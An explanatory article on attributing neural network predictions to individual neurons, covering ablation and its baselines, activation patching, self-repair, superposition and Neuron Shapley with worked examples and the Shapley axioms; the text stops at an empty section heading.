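# Attributing a network's predictions to individual neurons: Neuron Shapley, compositional explanations and ablation

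## Background: what it can mean for a neuron to be responsible

A neural network is a computer program made up of many small computing elements, called neurons. It learns its behaviour from examples. Neuron-level attribution is the attempt to work out which neurons a trained network's predictions depend on, and how heavily. It is part of interpretability, the branch of machine learning research that studies what happens inside trained networks. The motive is partly practical, because an engineer who can trace a biased prediction to a handful of neurons can switch them off, which is much quicker than retraining the network.

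*Neuron Shapley* (Ghorbani and Zou, 2020) divides a network's performance among its neurons, using a rule from game theory for dividing a joint reward among players. *Compositional Explanations of Neurons* (Mu and Andreas, 2020) instead describes the inputs that make a neuron fire, using logical formulas built from human labels, such as "water or river, but not blue".

### Neurons, filters and activations

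Neurons sit in layers, and numbers pass from each layer to the next. A neuron takes the numbers that the previous layer puts out, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the products together with a constant, and applies a simple nonlinear function to the sum. One common choice of function, the ReLU, replaces negative sums with zero. With inputs x₁ to xₙ, weights w₁ to wₙ and constant b, such a neuron outputs

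a = max(0, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b).

The number a is the neuron's activation for that input. A neuron "fires" when its activation is above a threshold the researcher chooses. Mu and Andreas counted any activation above zero in a text network, but only the top 0.5% of activations in an image network. Training sets the weights and the constant. Nobody decides in advance what a neuron will respond to, so researchers have to find out afterwards.

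Image networks mostly use convolutional filters. A filter is a small block of weights that covers only a patch of the picture, such as five by five positions. The network applies the same block at every position, so the filter's activation is a map of numbers, high where the patch contains a certain pattern and low elsewhere. In work on image networks, "neuron" (or "unit") usually means one whole filter. Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, studied the image classifier VGG-16, whose last convolutional layer has 512 filters. It was trained with labels for 365 types of scene, such as "airfield" and "hangar", but none for objects. One filter still came to respond to aeroplanes. The researchers could tell aeroplanes from other objects in a separate image collection with 85.6% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing, using only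 a threshold on that filter's peak activation. Larger networks have far more filters. Ghorbani and Zou worked with 17,216 in the classifier Inception-v3.

### Responsible for what?

The first step in any attribution is to specify what a neuron is responsible for. The performance measure, V, defines this by assigning a number to the network, either intact or with some neurons ablated. Ablating a neuron means replacing its output with a fixed, uninformative value, such as zero or its average output, without retraining the rest of the network.

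Ghorbani and Zou place almost no limits on V. It can be accuracy on a set of test images, or recall on one class (the share of zebra photographs that the network labels "zebra"). They also used accuracy on faces balanced by gender and race. In a study of deliberately doctored images, they used the attacker's success rate minus the network's accuracy on clean images.

The same filters can look nearly indispensable under one V and nearly irrelevant under another. Bau and colleagues set to zero the outputs of the 20 filters in that last layer of VGG-16 that mattered most for ski resorts. The network's accuracy at telling ski resorts from other scenes fell from 81.4% to 53.5%, where guessing would again give 50%. Removing only the top four, which respond to snow, mountains, houses and trees, lowered it to 64.0%. Removing all 20 barely changed accuracy over all 365 scene types, which went from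 53.3% to 52.6%.

V also determines whether an attribution is local or global. *Explaining by Removing* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) calls an explanation local if it covers an individual prediction, such as one patient's diagnosis, and global if it covers a model's behaviour across a whole dataset. The paper discusses inputs to a model, such as a patient's age, but the same distinction applies to neurons. An attribution is local if V is the score that a network gives to "zebra" for one photograph, and global if V is the network's accuracy over 25,000 photographs.

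When a global V is an average of scores on single examples, a neuron's global attribution is the average of its local ones. This is simple arithmetic when the attribution is the effect of removing the neuron, and Ghorbani and Zou list the corresponding property among those that uniquely determine the Shapley value. But averaging can hide effects that cancel out. If a neuron raises the probability of the correct label by ten percentage points on half of the images and lowers it by ten on the other half, its global score is zero, although it affects every prediction.

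### Removal, shares and descriptions

Even with V settled, asking whether a neuron is responsible can mean at least three things. Ablation shows what changes when the neuron is removed. The Shapley value gives the share of the result that is due to it. A compositional explanation (a logical formula of the Mu and Andreas kind) describes the input that makes it fire. These answers can differ completely for the same neuron.

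In a hypothetical network that recognises ski resorts with 80% accuracy, two neurons, A and B, both fire on snow. Later layers need this signal but can get it from either neuron. Removing just one of the two therefore leaves accuracy at 80%, while removing both lowers it to 50%.

The leave-one-out effect of A (the change in V when A alone is ablated) is zero because B still carries the signal. The effect of B is zero for the same reason. The pair is nevertheless worth 30 points, so a leave-one-out effect of zero does not show that a neuron is unimportant.

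The Shapley value instead divides the credit between A and B. It is the average improvement from restoring a neuron, taken over every order in which the ablated neurons could be restored. Restoring A first adds 30 points and restoring it after B adds none, so A gets 15. B gets 15 by the same reasoning, and the two shares add up to the 30 points that the pair contributes.

A compositional explanation describes when a neuron fires. Both A and B fire in response to snow, so "snow" is a correct description of each, but nobody could derive zero, 15 or 30 points from it. The description would still be correct if every later layer gave A a weight of zero. A compositional explanation therefore does not by itself assign a neuron any responsibility for a prediction.

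The two removal-based answers are much more closely related. Covert and colleagues treat removing a single item and computing a Shapley value as two ways of summarising the same kind of experiment, in which one removes things and observes the output. They trace this logic to John Stuart Mill's method of difference, which tests whether something is a cause by comparing a case that includes it with an otherwise identical case that lacks it. Zhang, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability*, likewise list Neuron Shapley beside direct removal among the methods that disturb a network's components. They use "component attribution" for any scoring of neurons, layers or larger parts, and set it next to the older practices of scoring a model's inputs and its training examples. When discussing input scoring, they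 give the standard reason for preferring Shapley values, which is that removing things one at a time misses their joint effects. This happens in the example of A and B.

The leave-one-out effect predicts how V will change if someone deletes this neuron and leaves the others alone. The Shapley value is a convention for dividing credit, which Ghorbani and Zou defend by listing properties that a fair division ought to have. Neither is the true amount of responsibility, and a Shapley value of 15 for A does not mean that deleting A will lower V by 15 points.

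Describing when a neuron fires is less directly related to its responsibility for a prediction, and recent work treats it as a separate problem. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) distinguishes input-based explanations, which approximate how the input determines the neuron's activation, from output-based ones, which approximate how the activation affects the network's output with everything else held fixed. The two may need different methods and different tests. In *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025) tested both kinds of description in large language models. The usual descriptions, based on the inputs that activate a neuron or a combination of neurons, failed to capture how the output changed when the researchers changed the activation. Descriptions based on the output did better, and combining both kinds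 worked best overall.

Bau and colleagues had already asked whether neurons that fire on trees play a causal role or whether the match is a spurious correlation. They tested this in their classifier by removing neurons, since even a better match between neuron and label would not show that the neuron had a causal role. Other researchers make the same distinction. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) gives seven arguments that certain neurons in the classifier InceptionV1 detect curves, and only one concerns how later neurons use the output. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) arranges claims about the inside of a network on a six-level scale. At the lowest level, a layer's activations merely contain some information about a property. A claim at the fifth level, that the property is used causally, requires an intervention.

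### When a single neuron is the wrong unit

All of this assumes that a neuron is a sensible thing to hold responsible, and often it may not be. Olah and colleagues describe a neuron in InceptionV1 that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. They looked for a subtle visual likeness among the three and found none. The neuron responds to whiskers and eyes, to furry legs, and to shiny car fronts. A neuron that fires for several unrelated concepts is called polysemantic. Mu and Andreas inspected 128 neurons in an image network by hand and judged 31% of them polysemantic, while the other 69% responded to some meaningful combination of concepts. The problem appears to be worse in language models, where, according to *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022), neurons with one clean meaning seem rare.

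The leading explanation is superposition, in which a layer represents more features than it has neurons by spreading features over many neurons in overlapping patterns. A feature here is a property of the input that a network represents, such as the presence of a car. Olah and colleagues found an apparent case in InceptionV1. One layer has a neuron that detects cars, with wheels at the bottom and windows at the top. The next layer has no such neuron, and spreads the car signal over several neurons that mainly detect dogs.

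Surprisingly, this can work, as a small example from Shi and colleagues shows. Take two features, f₁ and f₂, each equal to 1 when present and 0 when absent, and store both in the single number h = f₁ − f₂. To recover them, read a positive h as f₁ and a negative h as f₂. This fails only when both features are present, because they cancel. If each feature appears independently in 1% of inputs, that happens once in 10,000 inputs, so sharing causes few errors when features are rare. Elhage and colleagues saw the same effect in small networks trained to represent five artificial features in two dimensions. The networks kept only the two most important features when features were usually present, but stored additional ones in overlapping directions when features were rare.

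If a layer represents more features than it has neurons, some features must share neurons. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) shows this with the pigeonhole principle. However, sharing does not imply that a layer represents more features than it has neurons. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, reports that researchers have repeatedly observed polysemantic neurons, but adds that such neurons do not by themselves show that superposition is the cause.

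Shi and colleagues use a simple example to show that neurons can be polysemantic even when a layer has as many neurons as features. Rotating two features that sit on separate neurons by 45 degrees makes one neuron output (f₁ − f₂)/√2 and the other (f₁ + f₂)/√2. Both neurons are now polysemantic, but the layer has lost no information. Polysemantic neurons also appear in models with spare capacity. According to Shi and colleagues, nobody has measured how much each cause of polysemanticity contributes in a real trained network.

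Whatever the cause, attribution is harder when neurons and features don't match one to one. In the rotated example, ablating the first neuron leaves later layers with only the sum of f₁ and f₂. This damages both features, and the neuron's single score combines the two losses. A large score for the cat-and-car neuron would have the same problem, although a narrower V, such as recall on cats alone, would help somewhat. The opposite problem arises when a network spreads one feature over fifty neurons. Each neuron may have a tiny leave-one-out effect even if the network cannot do without the feature. Shapley values reduce this problem because they also count cases in which many of the fifty are already missing, but they still assign credit to individual neurons rather than to the feature.

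Many researchers have responded by giving up on neurons. They instead train a second network, a sparse autoencoder, to re-express a layer's activations as a larger set of rarely active features. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, argue that this was premature. They tested Llama 3.1 8B, an open language model, on sentences where the verb must agree with the subject ("The parents are", not "is"), using the gap between the two verb forms' scores as V. Keeping about 200 neurons and replacing the others of the same kind with their averages preserved nearly all of the intact model's performance. The same number of sparse autoencoder features did no better.

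Inside each of the model's processing blocks, a nonlinear function acts on every neuron separately. Circuits built from neurons at that point were about 100 times smaller than circuits built from the block's final outputs. Their explanation is that such a function gives individual neurons a special status, which an arbitrary rotation would destroy. Elhage and colleagues typically use the word "neuron" only for parts of a network with this kind of special status.

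Arora and colleagues also experimented with 50 questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" By changing the activation of one neuron, they could switch the model's top answer from the capital to the state in most cases. This is good evidence that a single neuron can affect a model's answer in a way people can understand. For the Dallas question alone, though, their method picked out 257 neurons, and they selected 23 of these by hand for their particularly meaningful descriptions. They concede that a reasonably complete circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

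## Removing one neuron at a time

The simplest way to find out whether a network depends on a neuron is to ablate the neuron and see what happens. A researcher first chooses a performance measure V and computes it for the intact network. The next step is to override one neuron's output with a baseline value, leave everything else alone, and compute V again on the same inputs. If N is the set of all neurons, the leave-one-out effect of neuron i is

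LOO(i) = V(N) − V(N without i).

If accuracy falls from 80% to 77%, the neuron's effect is 3 points. A negative effect means the network did better without the neuron. The intact network needs only one evaluation, so scoring n neurons takes n + 1 evaluations. Scoring the 17,216 filters that Ghorbani and Zou studied in Inception-v3, with V as accuracy over 25,000 photographs, would take about 430 million passes through the network.

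Many of these effects may be too small to measure. *The Fragility of Reasoning-Importance Attribution for Pruning Language Models* (2026) examined a language model with 250,880 neurons, with V defined as the model's error in predicting written-out reasoning. The median effect of a single neuron was 0.000024, well below the 0.0001 that rounding-sized disturbances alone produce. When neurons were scored on two separate halves of the data, the two rankings were almost unrelated (rank correlation 0.059, where 1 is perfect agreement).

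The paper's conclusion that single-neuron attribution is ill-posed at this scale cannot hold for every neuron and every V. In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) asked Llama-3-8B-Instruct whether statements were true or false. Replacing one neuron's activation with its value on a matching statement of the opposite kind removed 52.7% of the gap between the scores of the right and wrong answers. A rare neuron may therefore dominate a narrow V even if a typical neuron has no measurable effect on a broad one.

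### Choosing the baseline value

The result also depends on what replaces the neuron's output. Suppose a neuron outputs 10 on photographs with snow and 0 on all others, and half of the photographs contain snow. Zero ablation sets the output to 0 on every photograph, which is the normal value for one without snow. Mean ablation sets it to 5, which no real photograph produces. Resample ablation copies the neuron's output from another photograph picked at random, so a photograph with snow gets a 0 half the time.

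*Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) distinguishes two ways such a replacement can do damage. It can remove information that the neuron carried about the input (deletion), and it can also insert false information (spoofing), which can make the network treat the input as a different one or give later layers contradictory signals. Only the damage from deletion indicates how much the network needed the neuron.

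Let g(a) be the average gap between the ablated and intact networks' predictions when the component outputs a on every input. Their remedy, optimal ablation, uses the constant a* that minimises this gap. If a method's replacement values don't depend on the input, as in zero, mean and resample ablation, its damage is the average of g(a) over those values, which cannot be less than g(a*). Since a* also carries no information about the input, Li and Janson attribute any damage beyond g(a*) to spoofing.

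They measured the extra damage in GPT-2-small, an early language model, on sentences in which Mary and John go to a store and Mary gives something to John. The model has to predict the final name, John. They ablated attention heads, which move information between words, and whole blocks of neurons. They also compared each method with counterfactual ablation, which replaces an activation with its value on the same sentence with different names.

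| Baseline value | Optimal ablation's damage as a share of this method's (median component) | Rank correlation with counterfactual ablation |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 11.1% | 0.590 |
| Mean | 33.0% | 0.825 |
| Activation from another input | 17.7% | 0.828 |
| Optimal constant | 100% | 0.907 |

For the median component, zero ablation did about nine times as much damage as the optimal constant. However, finding the optimal constants for thousands of neurons would take a lot of computation, because Li and Janson find each one with a separate run of gradient descent, a step-by-step numerical search.

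However, zero is sometimes a better replacement value than the mean. In *On the Importance of Single Directions for Generalization*, Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018) ablated increasing numbers of filters in image classifiers and found that setting them to zero did significantly less damage than setting them to their mean. This is probably because the filters used the ReLU function, which often outputs zero. *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models* (2026) reports that mean ablation gave more variable results than zero ablation in models that score other models' answers.

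Changing the baseline seems to affect the size of an ablation's effect more than the conclusions about groups of neurons. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) compared zero and mean ablation on sets of neurons that two attribution methods had picked out in language models, and found correlations of 0.80 or higher between the resulting drops in accuracy. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) ablated the 0.1% of neurons in Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct with the highest scores for a given domain. Replacing the language neurons' activations with counterfactual values lowered accuracy by 19.6 points on language tasks and by 0.4 points on other tasks. Zero and mean ablation lowered accuracy less, but still lowered it more on a domain's own tasks than on others.

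### Why ablation is not removal

Whatever baseline value replaces a neuron's output, later layers still receive a number from that neuron. Shah, Ilyas and Mądry (2024) warn in *Decomposing and Editing Predictions by Modeling Model Computation* that ablation systematically shifts activations "off-distribution", away from the values that ordinary inputs produce. If the snow neuron outputs zero while its neighbours fire on skis and white slopes, later layers receive a combination that may never have occurred in training. Training adjusted those layers only for combinations that did occur, so a drop in V may partly reflect erratic behaviour in the later layers. Rushing and Nanda (2024) point out in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* that some of these internal states may be impossible to produce with any input.

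It is less clear how much this matters in practice. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) tested three common ways of editing activations. All three moved the network's internal states further from natural ones than two natural samples were from each other. But an unusual state does not necessarily cause the result. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) checked edits that had changed a language model's answer and found that at most 0.8% of them relied on abnormal activity in later layers. Those edits used activations from other inputs, or directions derived from those activations, so the finding is reassuring about methods of that kind but does not cover zero ablation.

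### Activation patching

In activation patching, the researcher chooses a neuron's replacement value by choosing a second prompt to take it from. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) uses the prompts "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in" as an example. The researcher saves a neuron's activation on the Louvre prompt, then runs the model on the Colosseum prompt with that neuron set to the saved value. If the model's score for "Rome" falls and its score for "Paris" rises, the neuron carries information about which landmark the sentence mentions. Both prompts are English sentences about a landmark's location, so a neuron that registers only those shared facts will show no effect. Zero ablation could disturb both the shared information and the information about which landmark is mentioned.

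Patching can go in either direction. Noising puts an activation from a corrupted run (here the Louvre prompt) into a clean run, and tests whether the original activation was necessary for the right answer. Denoising puts a clean activation into a corrupted run, and tests whether it is sufficient to restore the right answer. *Where Computation Lives Inside TabPFN* (2026) scores denoising as

restoration = (patched output − corrupted output) / (clean output − corrupted output).

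If the score for "Rome" minus the score for "Paris" is 4 in the clean run, −4 in the corrupted run and 0 after patching, the restoration is 0.5.

Noising and denoising can give opposite results for the same neuron. Suppose neuron C fires only if A and B both fire. Corrupting A alone stops C, so noising detects A. Restoring A alone does nothing because B is still corrupted, so denoising misses A. If C instead fires when either A or B does, noising A has no effect and denoising A restores C. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) proves more generally that noising cannot recover every input to an OR gate and denoising cannot recover every input to an AND gate. Leave-one-out ablation can also miss inputs to an OR gate because, like noising, it disturbs one neuron in an otherwise intact network.

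A successful restoration is also easy to overinterpret. Heimersheim and Nanda describe a hypothetical network that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a later neuron responds to the two words together. Restoring the later neuron alone brings back "Prize" because its clean activation already reflects the head's output, but the network still needs the head in ordinary use.

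Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026) prove in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* that the effect of patching a component includes interaction effects as well as the component's own effect. These interaction effects reflect how much the component's influence depends on the state of other components. They grow with the distance between the clean and patched activations, and are negligible only if the model behaves almost linearly between the two.

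### When a spare neuron hides the loss

The two snow neurons from the ski-resort example form an OR gate, which is why each has a leave-one-out effect of zero. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) tested three automated search methods on a small artificial OR gate, and none found both inputs.

Dropout, a common training technique, switches off a random fraction of neurons at each training step. Morcos and colleagues point out that a network can withstand this by storing the same information in several places. They trained networks on handwritten digits with dropout rates of 10%, 20% and 30%. Ablation reduced training accuracy only slightly until the share of ablated neurons reached the dropout rate, which ablating neurons one at a time would never reach. Beyond that point, accuracy fell much faster in networks that had memorised random labels than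 in networks trained on correct ones.

Leave-one-out effects therefore predict poorly what happens when several neurons are removed at once. Shah and colleagues tested this in ResNet-50, an image classifier with 22,720 filters. They ablated random sets of 5% of the filters, about 1,100 at a time, and tried to predict the result by adding up the individual effects. The correlation between predicted and actual results was 0.34. When they instead used scores fitted to the results of group ablations, the correlation was 0.65.

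### Self-repair

A spare neuron can mask the effect of removing another neuron without changing its own output. In self-repair, by contrast, later parts of the network change their output after an ablation, which makes up for some of the damage.

In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found this in a language model with 7 billion parameters (adjustable weights) by comparing two measures of a layer's importance. The direct effect is what the layer's output itself adds to the score of the model's preferred answer. The total effect is how much that score changes when researchers ablate the layer and let later layers respond. For most layers and prompts, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect. One would expect it to be at least as large, because ablating a layer should also break whatever depends on it.

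The researchers used 1,209 prompts about facts, such as which sport Honus Wagner played. They ablated one layer at a time, replacing its activations with those from 15 other prompts. When they ablated middle attention layers, changes in later layers restored about 70% of the lost score. At layer 23 of 32, a straight line relating direct effect to compensation explained 92% of the variance. The model was trained without dropout, which rules out dropout as the cause of the compensation, as earlier researchers had suggested it was.

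Part of the compensation came from later attention layers that contributed more than before. The rest came from later blocks of neurons that normally lower the preferred answer's score but now lowered it less. Rushing and Nanda call this second effect anti-erasure. Suppose an early component adds 1 to a score and a later one then subtracts 0.7 in response, for a net gain of 0.3. Ablating the early component also ends the subtraction, so the score falls by only 0.3.

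Rushing and Nanda looked for self-repair on ordinary text, ablating individual attention heads across a million tokens (words or pieces of words) in several models. They measured self-repair by predicting from a head's direct effect how much the correct token's score would drop, then subtracting the actual drop. If a head directly adds 0.5 to the score and ablating it lowers the score by only 0.2, self-repair is 0.3. Many heads in later layers showed some self-repair on average, but the amount varied enormously between tokens, and the model sometimes did better without the head.

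Some of this repair happened because these models divide their activations by a measure of their overall size before producing scores. Ablating a head usually makes that size smaller, so the division enlarges everything that remains. If a token's score is 15 and the smaller divisor raises all scores by 2%, the token gains 0.3, which offsets more than half the loss of a head that contributed 0.5. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this rescaling makes up for around 30% of a head's direct effect on average, though they call the figure a rough indication. Single neurons also compensated for ablated heads. In Llama-7B, the neuron that compensated most, out of 11,008 in the last layer, made up for at least 10% of one head's direct effect in over 40% of the cases they examined. It was not always the same neuron, and in the smaller Pythia-160M no neuron ranked in the top ten for compensation on more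 than 16% of tokens.

Rushing and Nanda doubted that self-repair had a single explanation. Ahmad and colleagues argue that it does, and that nothing needs to switch on after an ablation. They treat each baseline value as a dose. Suppose that a neuron outputs 6 on a true statement and 2 on the matching false one. The midpoint, 4, favours neither answer. If m is the midpoint, v the baseline value, and Δ the activation on the matching statement minus the activation on the original, the dose is

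λ = 2(m − v) / Δ.

A dose of 1 leaves the neuron's signal intact, 0 removes it and −1 reverses it. Setting this neuron to zero on the true statement gives a dose of −2, which reverses the signal and doubles its size. On the false statement the dose is +2, which doubles the correct signal instead of removing it.

In four language models, Ahmad and colleagues varied the dose on the one or two neurons that carried most of the true-or-false signal and measured the contributions of 81 later neurons and other small components. The contributions of 68 of these components changed linearly with the dose. Of those, 52 were what they call counterweights, which support the answer more, or oppose it less, as the main signal weakens. Lines fitted to three doses also predicted the results at doses in between fairly well. Rescaling explained at most 4.5% of the compensation they checked, much less than Rushing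 and Nanda's estimate would suggest, but the two studies used different tasks and interventions. The main experiments cover a single true-or-false task. In a further check on GPT-2 Small, seven of ten attention heads followed the same pattern.

*LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) gives independent evidence that this kind of opposition exists before any ablation. In five of seven model families, each layer's output tended to point partly against the previous layer's output during ordinary use. The average cosine similarity was about −0.2, where −1 means exactly opposite and 0 means unrelated. When the researchers removed one layer's contribution, the next layer's output turned to point in the direction of the removed contribution, most strongly in the earlier layers.

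Whether self-repair makes a leave-one-out effect wrong depends on what the effect is meant to measure. In Rushing and Nanda's example, 0.2 is exactly the effect of deleting the head, but it is a bad estimate of the 0.5 that the head contributes directly in the intact model. McGrath and colleagues leave open whether responsibility lies with the layer that normally performs the function or with the parts that compensate for its loss.

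Ablating several components together can expose the backups. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) removes the attention heads that normally supply the name in the Mary-and-John task, then ablates again to find which other heads have become important. This identified the known backup heads in GPT-2-small with a score of 0.941, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. The score was only 0.426 when the method started from a random set of heads whose removal did similar damage, so it works only if the researcher already knows which heads to remove first. Trying every combination is impractical. The filters in Inception-v3 form about 148 million pairs, and testing all of them would still miss a signal with three copies.

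## Sharing credit among neurons with the Shapley value

Leave-one-out ablation can't reveal the importance of a neuron that has a spare copy, because the copy compensates for its removal. The Shapley value also counts the neuron's effect in every partly ablated version of the network, including those without the copy.

### Neurons as players

In game theory, a cooperative game consists of a set of players and a rule that assigns a reward to every coalition of them. A network can be treated as such a game in which the neurons are the players and the reward V(S) is the network's performance when only the neurons in coalition S are intact. V(N) is then the performance of the complete network, and V(∅) is its performance with every neuron ablated.

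The players can be any non-overlapping parts of a network, not just single neurons, as Stier, Gianini and colleagues note in *Analysing Neural Network Topologies* (2019). They also sketch a version in which whole layers are the players. Ghorbani and Zou use convolutional filters. They ablate a filter by fixing its output at its average over a set of images, although they call this "zeroing out". The choice of baseline value matters at least as much here as for leave-one-out effects, because it is used to compute V(S) for every coalition except the complete network.

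A network with n neurons has 2ⁿ coalitions. Three neurons form eight, few enough to check by hand. For the 17,216 filters of Inception-v3, the number of coalitions has 5,183 digits, so researchers have to estimate Shapley values from a sample of coalitions.

### The formula

The Shapley value of neuron i is its marginal contribution, the change in V at the moment of its return, averaged over all n! orders in which the emptied network's neurons could come back:

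φᵢ = (1/n!) Σ_π [V(P ∪ {i}) − V(P)].

Here π runs through the orders, and P is the set of neurons that come before i in π.

Many orders lead to the same P. If a coalition S comes before neuron i, its members can return in |S|! different orders, and the neurons after i can return in (n − |S| − 1)! orders. Counting the orders in this way turns the formula into a sum over coalitions that do not contain i:

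φᵢ = Σ_S [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [V(S ∪ {i}) − V(S)].

The Shapley value gives every coalition size from 0 to n − 1 the same total weight, 1/n, and splits that weight equally among the coalitions of that size.

The term in which S contains every neuron except i is the leave-one-out effect, and its weight is 1/n. That is a third of the average in a network with three neurons, but about 0.006% in Inception-v3. Removing i will often have a similar effect when only a few other filters are missing, but most of the weight is on coalitions missing a large share of the filters.

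### A worked example

Suppose a network has three neurons, A, B and C. It works (V = 1) if C is intact and at least one of A and B is intact too. Otherwise V = 0. A and B might be two detectors of the same pattern, and C a later neuron that passes their signal on. There are six orders in which the neurons could return:

| Order of restoration | Contribution of A | Contribution of B | Contribution of C |
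|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| A, C, B | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| B, A, C | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| B, C, A | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| C, A, B | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| C, B, A | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Average | 1/6 | 1/6 | 4/6 |

C makes the difference whenever A or B returns before it, which happens in four of the six orders. A makes the difference only if it returns after C and before B.

The sum over coalitions gives the same answer. For C, the coalitions are ∅, {A}, {B} and {A, B}, with weights 2/6, 1/6, 1/6 and 2/6. C adds nothing to the first and 1 to each of the others, so its share is 4/6. A adds 1 only to {C}, which has weight 1/6, so its share is 1/6.

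The leave-one-out effects are 1 for C and 0 for both A and B, because A and B can each replace the other, like the two snow neurons in the ski-resort example.

The same game appears in economics as a market for gloves. In *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics*, Shapley (1967) gives some traders one left glove each and others one right glove each. A pair sells for a dollar, and a single glove is worthless. With one left glove and two right ones, the Shapley value gives 0.667 dollars to the owner of the left glove, who corresponds to C, and 0.167 dollars to each of the others, who correspond to A and B.

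Shapley contrasted this with a competitive market, where the price of the glove in oversupply would be zero, just like the leave-one-out effects of A and B. In his table, when there are five right gloves to one left glove, each right glove is worth only 0.033 dollars. A neuron's share likewise shrinks as the number of interchangeable copies grows, so a low Shapley value may just mean that the network has many neurons with the same function.

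In the glove market, Shapley attributed the small share of traders with the oversupplied glove to their weak bargaining power. Neurons do not bargain, so giving A and B a sixth each needs a different justification.

### The axioms

The usual argument is that any fair division should have certain properties, and that only the Shapley value has all of them. There are four:

- Zero contribution: if adding neuron i to a coalition never changes V, then φᵢ = 0. A filter whose weights are all zero is an example.
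- Symmetry: if adding i always has the same effect as adding j, for every coalition that contains neither, then φᵢ = φⱼ.
- Additivity: if V = V₁ + V₂, then a neuron's share of V is its share of V₁ plus its share of V₂.
- Efficiency: the shares sum to V(N) − V(∅).

Ghorbani and Zou illustrate a practical use of additivity with a medical model running in several hospitals. The hospitals may be unable to share patient data, but each can compute the neurons' shares for its own patients, and the results can then be added up. This works when overall performance is a sum or weighted average of the hospitals' scores, but not when it is, for example, the accuracy at the worst-performing hospital.

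A neuron with a Shapley value of zero may still have a significant role, as a reviewer of Ghorbani and Zou's paper pointed out, so the converse of the zero-contribution property does not hold. The paper includes an example in which two neurons help if both are present or both absent, and do harm if only one is present. Say V is 1 in the first two cases and 0 otherwise. Starting with both neurons removed, restoring the first lowers V by 1 and restoring the second raises it by 1. Averaged over both orders, each neuron's contribution is zero. Ablating either one alone from the full network, however, lowers V from 1 to 0, so the leave-one-out effects show a dependence on these neurons that the Shapley values do not.

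The proof that no other division satisfies the four axioms is short enough to follow with the three-neuron example. It starts with very simple games in which V is 1 if every neuron in some set R is intact, and 0 otherwise. Neurons outside R get nothing (zero contribution), those inside get equal shares (symmetry), and the shares sum to 1 (efficiency). Each neuron in R must therefore get 1/|R|. The next step is to write any other game as a sum of these simple games, with positive or negative multiples. For the example,

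V = (A and C both intact) + (B and C both intact) − (A, B and C all intact),

where each bracket is 1 if true and 0 if false. The last term corrects for counting the complete network twice. By additivity, C gets 1/2 + 1/2 − 1/3 = 2/3, while A and B get 1/2 − 1/3 = 1/6 each.

The first three axioms do not determine the formula on their own, because doubling every neuron's share would still satisfy them. Ghorbani and Zou list only these three and say that they determine the formula, but their proof uses efficiency, since it requires the shares in each simple game to add up to 1. Their definition of the problem also includes efficiency.

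Some earlier researchers doubted that the axioms apply to neural networks. Accuracy can rise when a network loses neurons, and two coalitions may achieve less together than the sum of what each achieves alone. Stier and colleagues concluded that they could not derive symmetry, efficiency and additivity for such a measure. In *Neuron ranking*, Adamczewski and Park (2019) thought that efficiency could fail and that the division of credit might not be unique.

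The Shapley shares add up to V(N) − V(∅) and are unique even if V falls when certain neurons are restored. In any order of restoration, the marginal contributions are successive differences in V, so the intermediate values cancel in their sum. *Uniqueness of the Shapley Value* (Neyman, 1989) proves that the axioms determine the value of any given game, provided that they also hold for its subgames (the same game with some players left out) and for sums and differences of these. If V does fall, the only effect is that some shares may be negative, which means that those neurons lower V on average.

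Leave-one-out effects have no such fixed total. In the three-neuron example they happen to sum to 1, which is the correct total. For the two snow neurons they sum to zero, although the pair is worth 30 points. The sum can also be too large. *The Shapley Value*, a set of lecture slides by Jackson, Leyton-Brown and Shoham, describes a game worth 1 if every player takes part and 0 otherwise. Each player's leave-one-out effect is 1, so with a hundred players the effects sum to 100, whereas the Shapley value gives each player 1/100.

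### What the shares add up to

Ghorbani and Zou write that the shares sum to V(N), the performance of the complete network. This is correct only if the network scores zero when every filter is ablated. When V is accuracy, that score is never exactly zero, because the ablated network still predicts the same class for every image, and some images belong to that class.

For Inception-v3 the difference hardly matters. The network chooses among 1,000 classes, so giving the same answer every time is right for about 0.1% of images. Ghorbani and Zou also studied SqueezeNet, a smaller network that they trained to classify faces as male or female. It was 98.0% accurate on test images split roughly 60 to 40 between the two classes. With the information from all its filters removed, the network gives the same answer for every image and scores about 60% or 40%, depending on which answer it gives. The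 shares of its 2,976 filters therefore sum to about 38 or 58 points rather than 98.

Adding a constant to V doesn't change any filter's share, because the constant cancels out of every marginal contribution. But it does change the total, and therefore each share's percentage of it. If the total is 38 points, a filter with a share of 3.8 points accounts for a tenth of what the filters contribute. If the total were 98, the same share would be less than 4%.

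Stier and colleagues avoid the problem by subtracting the emptied network's accuracy from every V(S). Adamczewski and Park use plain accuracy and assign the empty coalition a value of zero.

### From lesion studies to Neuron Shapley

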